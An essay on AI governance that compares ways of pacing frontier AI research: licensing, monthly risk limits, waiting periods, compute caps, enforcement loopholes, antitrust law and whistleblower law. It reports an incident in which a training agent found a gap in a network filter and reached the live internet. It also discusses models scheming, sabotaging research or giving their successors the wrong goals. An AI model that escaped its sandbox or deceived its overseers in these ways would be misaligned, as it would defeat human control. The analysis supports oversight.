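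*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these and other industries for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It focuses most on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where harm can spread quickly and irreversibly. American rules on the most dangerous pathogens combine the two designs. Laboratories must register and their staff must pass a security check, but certain experiments, such as some that make a pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval. That combination would probably suit AI best, provided the list of uses that need separate approval stays short.

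### What counts as AI research

Someone has to write that list. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that people in Washington and San Francisco support pacing without knowing what it would mean in practice. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. The published proposals define the boundary of AI research in four quite different ways.

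*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has the widest definition of "software R&D", which includes running machine-learning experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering. The AI Futures Project would have auditors decide whether a model is "conducting or assisting with AI R&D", ideally with exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring.

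In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that it remained unclear what would count as meaningful approval. The narrowest line would cover only what Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei says he wants to draw the legal line somewhere between full RSI and the mundane uses of AI.

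Read literally, the four definitions would sort five common uses like this:

| Use | Software R&D | Conducting or assisting | 2024 red line | Full RSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion while an engineer writes a training program | Inside | Inside | Outside, since the engineer accepts each suggestion | Outside |
| An agent speeds up the basic calculations on the lab's chips | Inside | Inside | Crossed if nobody approves the change | Outside |
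| A model filters and writes training data | Probably inside | Inside | Crossed if nobody approves the data | Outside |
| An agent tests a new model for dangerous behaviour | Inside | Exempt, if the exemption survives | Outside, since testing alone improves nothing | Outside |
| An agent designs and runs training experiments | Inside | Inside | Crossed without human approval and help | Crossed only once people no longer intervene in the work or understand it |

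The two wide definitions cover code completion, so nearly every engineer's computer would need a licence and the agency would learn very little. Full RSI is too narrow a definition, because a lab could automate almost all of its research and avoid needing a licence by keeping a few people involved.

The uses in between are hard to classify. Amodei counts speeding up the calculations on chips among the "mundane and unremarkable activities", but an agent that makes those calculations 20% faster gives the lab as much extra computing as 20% more chips. Safety tests can also be used for training. If a lab builds a test of whether a model can break into a server, it can train the model to hack by rewarding it for succeeding. AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

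An agency could avoid some of these arguments by basing the requirement on what an agent may do on its own, whatever the lab calls the task. For example, a lab might need the agency's approval before it lets agents start training runs, or change a frontier model's training code, without a person signing off on each step. The requirement would then cover the agent that runs its own experiments but not code completion. Whether it covered the other three would depend on the access the lab gives them.

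Such a rule would need to limit total computing power as well as computing power per run. If unapproved runs were limited only to 1,000 chip-hours each, a lab could do 1,000 runs of 900 chip-hours and use 900,000 chip-hours without approval. The people approving runs would also have to read what they approve, which is difficult to write into a law.

### What the proposals would require

Clymer and colleagues developed two thresholds, each with two safeguards, at a 20-person workshop. A lab reaches the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then it should understand the safety-critical details of how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. A lab reaches the second threshold when agents could develop catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with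 help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. By then it should quickly tell its government about new catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to keep spies and its own models from taking its software.

Anthropic may already have passed the first threshold. If Kwa is right that AI has more than doubled a researcher's output there, giving up the agents would cut output by more than half, while laying off half the staff would probably cut it by less than half, because those who stayed would each have more chips. But a law could hardly depend on comparing two things that the lab hasn't done. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

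Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test an advanced model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) before using it internally. Companies would also give staff different levels of access, and work with government agencies to share information about the model and agree emergency plans. A technical team would supervise internal use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. These measures include most elements of a licensing system, but the company still makes the decisions itself.

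Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would involve the government much more. The essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally
- mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations that they license
- embedded evaluators in every frontier lab
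- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, probably in the form of a waiting period
- pacing the frontier of AI.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, when they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. But he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

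### A limit of 1% risk a month

In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project proposed a more ambitious system in which the government would limit the risk itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum, for example 1% a month.

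The example starts from the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the assessors in the example expect this to take a year and a half, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. They think regulation could cut the chance to about 40% without letting China get ahead. With three companies, each running an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is:

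1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

The full-speed risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by more than half. But it doesn't limit the number of months. If the same three companies took twice as long at 1% a month, the total risk would rise to 66%. A regulator would therefore also need to limit the total risk, or lower the monthly limit over time.

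A 1% monthly risk of permanently losing human control is very high by the standards of other industries. AI Futures Project notes that the FAA allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the roughly 730 hours in a month, a 1% risk is almost 14,000 times as high.

The FAA's figure also rests on decades of flights and tests of individual parts, while the AI figure would rest on assessors' opinions. Suppose three assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.9% and 3%. If their estimates are weighted equally, the average is 1.4% and the lab has to stop. If the most worried assessor gets a tenth of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average is 0.9% and the lab may continue. Someone would still have to choose the weights, although AI Futures Project would prevent some favouritism by using the same ones for every company.

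### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

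TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a proposal that would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model. No other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Stanciuc cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the draft makes a model much harder to block than under the FRONTIER Act and sets no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies". The company later promised to rewrite the clause that overrides some state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

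The thresholds in Anthropic's draft aren't especially high. They mirror those in California's law, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But California uses its thresholds to decide what a lab must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove in court that harm on that scale was imminent. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Commerce Department would have had to show that a much worse attack was imminent. It also couldn't have acted just because a lab's research was speeding up.

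The draft's requirement that officials petition a court does protect companies from an official with a grudge. Amodei's November essay seems to strike a different balance, with "a well-defined administrative process" instead. It also treats federal law as a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), who is usually critical of such essays, strongly agrees with that part in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

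### OpenAI's reviews and its September pause

OpenAI already has an approval system under its Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity, so OpenAI has applied that threshold at least once.

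OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment. Before and during internal deployment, OpenAI tests its alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against misuse. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

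OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, explained that the company required an alignment evaluation of Astra before "broader internal deployment". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) doesn't define "broader", which seems to leave room for a small team to direct thousands of agents before the model passes.

The system failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that should have searched only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet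 blocked* (2026).

The pause is good evidence that a lab can stop its own frontier work at short notice. The safety case was also useful because it stated its assumptions, so OpenAI could see which one had failed. But the reviewers had accepted that false assumption, and OpenAI wrote the argument, judged it and decided when to resume. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a "north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

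### Limiting capability by perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on AI in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and would evolve over time, and a lab would have to prove it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about any limit that moves, but a moving limit could still delay a lab that lacked the safeguards.

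Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The loss is the average per token of the −log *p* terms that distillation also tries to reduce, measured on text the model has never seen, and:

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports loss figures from OpenAI's tests on its private code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, labs would agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

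Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections. Each lab tests its models on its own code, so 0.76 at one lab may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another. Perplexity also doesn't capture what a model learns after pre-training. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to both models and encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

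An outside evaluator could make perplexity comparable across labs by testing every lab's models on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character, since labs divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan's other objection is more serious, because the models most useful for automated research get much of their skill from the later stages of training. Perplexity might still work as one of several triggers for a review, but a lab could automate its research without setting off that trigger.

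### Whether anyone can judge the evidence

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by AI Futures Project at the end of November, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases for now. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover therefore expects dangerous projects to go ahead with official approval.

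When the science isn't good enough to show whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the lab must prove its model safe, an honest assessor has to refuse every application, which amounts to a pause. If the government must prove the model dangerous, as in Anthropic's draft, nearly everything passes. Most of the proposals say too little about the burden of proof.

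Westover also thinks that even perfect assessments of each model would come too late. Developing AI at full speed and planning to stop just before it becomes dangerous is risky, because the means of stopping may work less well than expected. Reviewing how one model is used also doesn't account for the chance that someone steals the methods behind it. Other countries have little reason to trust a company's promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would show that the company was serious.

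Westover would rather restrict research directly, for instance by banning AI research that uses any model made after January 2026. Another option is to limit the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

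The best reply is in AI Futures Project's own earlier proposal, which argues that a fixed limit on computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A lab should also withdraw any model it catches trying to give its successor the wrong goals, which a limit on computing power doesn't require. Lifland, who also works at AI Futures Project, agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own assessments.

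The two sides disagree mainly about timing, since Westover also wants a science of risk assessment and accepts that this science should help set the pace. A limit on research computing could start before that science exists, and the power to suspend could be reserved for cases where something has visibly gone wrong, as it had at OpenAI in September.

### Incumbents and political misuse

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. Established labs have safety teams, records of past tests and staff who know the regulators, while a new competitor would have to acquire these before it earned much. Lehane argues that the rules should cover only the handful of well-resourced labs with the most capable systems, and should not entrench them. Exempting smaller companies helps until one gets close to the frontier, when it would need approval for the model that made it a serious competitor.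 An agency could reduce established labs' advantage by paying for new entrants' assessments and publishing examples of successful applications.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. An official can delay one company's application and approve another's, and both decisions may look reasonable when the evidence is complicated. The AI Futures Project considers limits on computing power safer in this respect, because they apply equally to every company and a breach is easier to prove. If VandeHei's account of secret vetting is right, officials can already block models without a licensing law. A law that set deadlines, required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal to a judge might restrain officials more than the current informal arrangement does.

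### How enforceable approval is

An unapproved agent runs on the same servers as an approved one, so outsiders are unlikely to notice a breach. Evaluators embedded in the lab could find one in its records, especially if the rule covers large training runs, which leave clear traces. An agency can count labs, models and training runs, but it has no unit for measuring risk.

Approval does well on withholding because the agents run on computers that the lab controls, usually within reach of American courts. OpenAI's 35-second stop shows that a lab can switch them off almost immediately. The lab keeps whatever the agents have already discovered. Only a few companies would need a licence, but the agency would need skilled people to examine each one.

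A lab could evade a badly written rule within days by calling a new model a variant of an approved one, or by describing capability research as safety testing. It could also pay another company to generate training data with its model and send the results back. AI Futures Project would close this loophole by banning the purchase of AI-generated data. A rule based on who may start training runs would take longer to evade, because the lab would have to falsify its records or keep people approving work they don't understand.

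An approval requirement would slow the leading lab more if the agency refused applications more often. If the agency approved every application, the lab would lose only the time each review takes, and its agents could keep running on the previous model during the review.

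## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period, a lab that has finished training a model may test and sell it, but for a set number of days must use only older models for its research. The delay is fixed in advance, so it doesn't depend on how long a review takes.

An official enforcing this rule needs to know when training ended and what the lab has used the model for since. The official doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe, which Westover thinks nobody can yet show. Checking how the lab has used the model still requires a definition of AI research, as a licence does, but a mistake matters less because the lab can use the model anyway once the wait is over.

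### How long the wait would be

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to improve future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Weeks earlier, the company had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Dario Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

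Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this proposal and Anthropic's own 14-day wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

AI Futures Project suggests a wait of nine months as its best guess. That would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or give its successor the wrong goals. The group also considered a capability ceiling, which would let labs use any model below a set level, whatever its age. It thinks a single country could hold the ceiling constant only if it were set fairly high.

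Anthropic announced a second delay on the same day. It postponed pre-training its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Importantly, its researchers can keep looking for better training methods during the delay.

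### How far behind a lab would fall

Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every 45 days, on day 0, day 45, day 90 and so on. On day 100, its researchers could use these models:

| Waiting period | Newest model allowed | Versions behind | Next model becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | 0 | Day 135 |
| 14 days | Day 45 | 1 | Day 104 |
| 60 days | Day 0 | 2 | Day 105 |
| 90 days | Day 0 | 2 | Day 135 |
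| Nine months (270 days) | 180 days before day 0 | 6 | Day 135 |

Under the 14-day rule, this lab is one version behind for 14 of every 45 days and up to date for the other 31. Under the 90-day rule, it is always two versions behind.

If AI speeds up the lab's work so much that the lab finishes a model every 15 days, the 90-day rule leaves it six versions behind instead of two. The rule becomes stricter as the feedback loop gets faster, without anyone amending it. AI Futures Project also sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to change little and so have less reason to object.

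### The delays that models predict

Lifland ran the main proposals through AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. One of the model's two milestones is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The other is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
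|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A waiting period delays later milestones by more than its own length, because researchers with weaker AI assistants take longer to produce the next model, and that model then has to wait as well.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues during the wait with a model that is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, whereas 126 days is about a third of a year.

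Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pre-training pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is small because the training run, when it starts, benefits from six more weeks of research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls such unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could cause a sudden jump in capability later, or that China could steal them. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic risks commercially, but it gives little indication of how much later powerful AI arrives.

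All these figures are medians from very wide distributions. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it would probably achieve less.

The underlying forecast is even less certain than the delays. AI Futures Project's median date for the white-collar milestone is July 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI is slower to learn which experimental results will hold up in real use, because such judgement is hard to train. That change alone moved the milestone from June 2027 to February 2029, a difference of 20 months, which is at least four times the longest delay in the table.

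Limits on research computing seem to gain more time than waiting periods. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would gain about a year, well above anything modelled for a 90-day wait, though a stricter wait or a looser cap would narrow the gap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), forum users elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally combine the two. They consider the choice close enough to favour whichever is politically easier. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has most of its effect later.

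### Letting the public have the model first

A waiting period that applies only to research lets customers use a new model before the lab's own researchers do. At present, the researchers usually get it first. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is dangerous because the model that does the research inside a lab shapes the goals of its successors. If something goes wrong at that stage, delaying the later public release may not help. Outsiders also learn what AI can do only after the lab has moved on to something stronger.

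The essay acknowledges that public release lets other companies use the model for their own research or distil it. It argues that the benefits outweigh this drawback, and favours releasing models close to automating AI research to the public before using them for research internally.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't produce that order. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so a new model could be doing research on day 15, before the public can use it.

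### Ways round the rule

Labs update their models constantly, and the easiest way to evade a waiting period is to call each new version an update. Suppose a model counts as new only if it scores five points higher than the previous version on some test. A lab could make ten updates of four points each and gain 40 points without waiting.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait. In the example, the second update would then be eight points ahead and would trigger the rule. From that point the whole family of related models would be covered, including versions the lab hadn't finished. An auditor would need the test scores of every version and would have to rerun some of the tests, in case the lab had trained a model to do badly on them.

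The end of training can be just as hard to define. A lab might count the waiting period from the end of pre-training, spend three months on reinforcement learning, and then use a far better model the day it is ready. Under annawang's proposal, the waiting period starts when the lab files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. It doesn't reveal the weights, but changing even one of them produces a different hash, so a model that the lab has trained further needs a new filing and a new wait. The auditor would compare the hashes of the models running on the lab's servers with the filed hashes and their dates.

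The rule does not depend on when training ends. A lab that trained continuously and filed a version every day would always be working with one exactly as old as the rule requires. Urgent repairs would otherwise have to wait too, so the proposal lets the auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

Exemptions for safety work create another loophole. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period restricts only research aimed at better capabilities, so its staff may use a new model for safety research from the first day, and some of that research also makes models more capable. One answer is to allow safety research only within the share of computing power whose results labs would have to publish under AI Futures Project's proposal. An auditor would then look for safety projects outside that share and check that the published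 results were complete. annawang's version bans all internal use except safety testing, so the auditor doesn't have to define AI research, but the ban also applies to staff who do other work, such as accountants.

A lab can also stockpile the new model's work during the wait. It could have the model write training data or design experiments under the label of testing, and nothing would look wrong until the lab used the results, which it could do as soon as the period ended. A model that wrote a billion tokens of training data a day would produce 90 billion during a 90-day wait.

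Records of the lab's computing could expose this. Larsen and Dean propose a log that lists, for each job in which a model produces text, the user, the model, the time and whether the output feeds into training. Entries for research jobs would also name the datasets and the agent that started the job. An auditor could take a training run, trace its data back to the model that wrote it and check the date. The log would have no transcripts for customers if the lab has promised them not to keep any, so the lab could hide the work more easily by having an outside partner with such an account do it.

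Lifland adds two dodges that happen partly outside the lab. The lab could do its research with a competitor's newest model, or run its own restricted model on chips the auditor doesn't know about. To catch these, an auditor would check payments to other AI companies and compare the logs with the total stock of chips. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error in such accounts to about 6%, even if a lab tried to cheat. For OpenAI in 2025, 6% of its computing power was still about 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as the whole company had in 2023.

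### Objections from both sides

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise close to worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI nobody can stop. If all progress ceased during each 14-day wait, the total gain would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even this is too high, because progress continues during the waits. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless.

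Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably. He calls it "non-negligible" and good practice for a longer wait, but believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a middle course in which one lab stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no other lab follows. Irving doubts that a deal conditional on others' behaviour is easier to get, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. This should be less of a problem for a waiting period than for most promises, provided an outside auditor confirms the dates.

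People who want AI to advance quickly have mostly argued against pauses, not waiting periods. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter and might mean that superintelligence never arrives. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first during a pause. The investment argument is weaker against a waiting period, since labs could keep training models and sell them from the first day. It would be stronger against a nine-month wait, which might make investors question the value of the next training run.

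### What antitrust law allows

Labs could agree on a waiting period without new legislation, and AI Futures Project thinks coordination between companies might be enough for some of its proposals. In the United States, they would have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

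Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is safe under antitrust law because the company adopted it alone, without an agreement with competitors. Competitors may also copy the policy independently. The legal risk arises when executives assure one another that each will wait if the rest do. Labs compete largely by releasing better models sooner, so a customer could claim that such an agreement delayed a better product and sue for three times its losses.

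Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs would do better to argue that a shared wait helps the market, for instance by giving customers properly tested models.

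Authorities have also pursued companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, the labs would be delaying technology they consider dangerous. A judge might find that difference persuasive, but the engineers made a similar argument and lost.

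Informal encouragement from the White House or other officials for a shared waiting period wouldn't protect the labs in court either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government's tacit approval of oil companies' scheme gave them no immunity.

Companies have safer options. They may lobby together for a law, and obeying it afterwards is not a conspiracy. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue, though customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act provides a legal defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence, but officials would have to be willing to treat slower AI research as a national defence matter. The pending bill on sharing information about attackers wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover agreements about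 the pace of research.

Any agreement would also need a way for labs to check on one another. Exchanging training schedules would add to their legal risk and reveal their plans. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by telling the labs only whether each had complied.

### How enforceable a waiting period is

Nobody outside a lab can tell which model its researchers are using. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could find a breach of the waiting period, probably within days if the lab files hashes and runs only registered models.

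A waiting period is measured in days, which are easier to measure than the units of any lever discussed so far, and an auditor can identify model versions by their hashes. Deciding whether one model is significantly more capable than another requires tests, which bring back some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid. A lab can cut off its researchers' access to a model, but no regulator can undo what they learned while they had it.

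Regulators would need to watch only a few labs and any outside companies that do research for them. Without registered hashes, a lab could evade the rule in a day by renaming a model. Registration would mean that a lab had to falsify its logs or find unrecorded chips to evade the rule, and either would involve enough people that one of them might disclose it.

A waiting period directly slows the leading lab, but its effect on other labs depends on how the rule is worded. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a lab in second place can use each of its new models in research immediately. It could also do its research with the leader's newest model, if that is already on sale, while the leader's own staff still have to wait.

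## Insiders and whistleblowers as the means of enforcement

A lab that breaks a waiting period harms no customer and leaves no trace outside its own servers. Officials can learn of it from the lab itself, from an embedded evaluator or from someone who works there. The lab has a reason to keep quiet, and the evaluators are few and work mostly from records. A log may list a job as safety testing even though the engineer who started it knows it was something else. Every rule on internal work therefore depends partly on whether staff can report what they see without ruining themselves.

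### One engineer's report

Suppose a large Californian lab has promised to wait 90 days before using a new model for research. It made this promise in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. On day 20, an engineer who maintains the computing cluster notices hundreds of agents designing training experiments with the new model, under the label "safety testing". SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the lab is probably breaking state law.

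The engineer can tell a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the lab must also run an anonymous internal channel. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates and show the reports to its directors every quarter, except any director accused in a report. The engineer can also go directly to the state's Attorney General, who runs a hotline, or to a federal authority. California law doesn't protect a report to a journalist or an outside safety group.

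A useful report would give dates, job names and the version of the model, none of which reveals how the lab trains its models. If the engineer has to describe a secret method, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Courts are less sympathetic to employees who copy far more than they need.

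If the lab fires the engineer, the engineer must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. A judge can order the lab to reinstate the engineer while the case is pending, and must consider whether the firing would deter other staff from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend that order.

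The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so the engineer's lawsuit is the greater threat to the lab. The lab faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its framework. SB 53 doesn't expressly let anyone order the lab to switch off the agents.

### Dangerous but legal

Now suppose the lab mentioned the 90-day wait only in an internal memo to staff, and never put it in its framework. Skipping the wait is then legal, and the engineer loses most of their protection.

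SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a danger that isn't illegal. LawAI points out that this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team. Contractors are excluded, even though labs often hire them to test models. The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, so an employee would have to connect the early use of a model to a single incident above SB 53's high threshold for casualties or damage. Fist and colleagues think these protections could cover automated AI research. That seems right if agents are evading control, but much less so if research is only going twice as fast.

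Even a protected report might achieve little. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act where nobody has broken the law, and no federal agency has established that such risks are its responsibility. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply in such cases, because there is no suspected violation to report. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think California could make up for some of the law's weaknesses by interpreting it generously.

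Federal law has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. It protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, so the engineer might be covered if the lab had lied to investors about the wait. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. They find it unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

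New York is an exception among the states. Its RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but its general labour law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk.

### The European channel

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted online channel for reports about providers of general-purpose models. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

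| | SB 53 | California's general law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Staff who deal with critical safety risks | All employees | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and relatives |
| Dangerous but legal conduct | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Not covered | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
| Who may receive a report | Attorney General, federal authorities, people in the company with authority | Any government agency, people in the company with authority | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies such as the AI Office |
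| Going public | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent |

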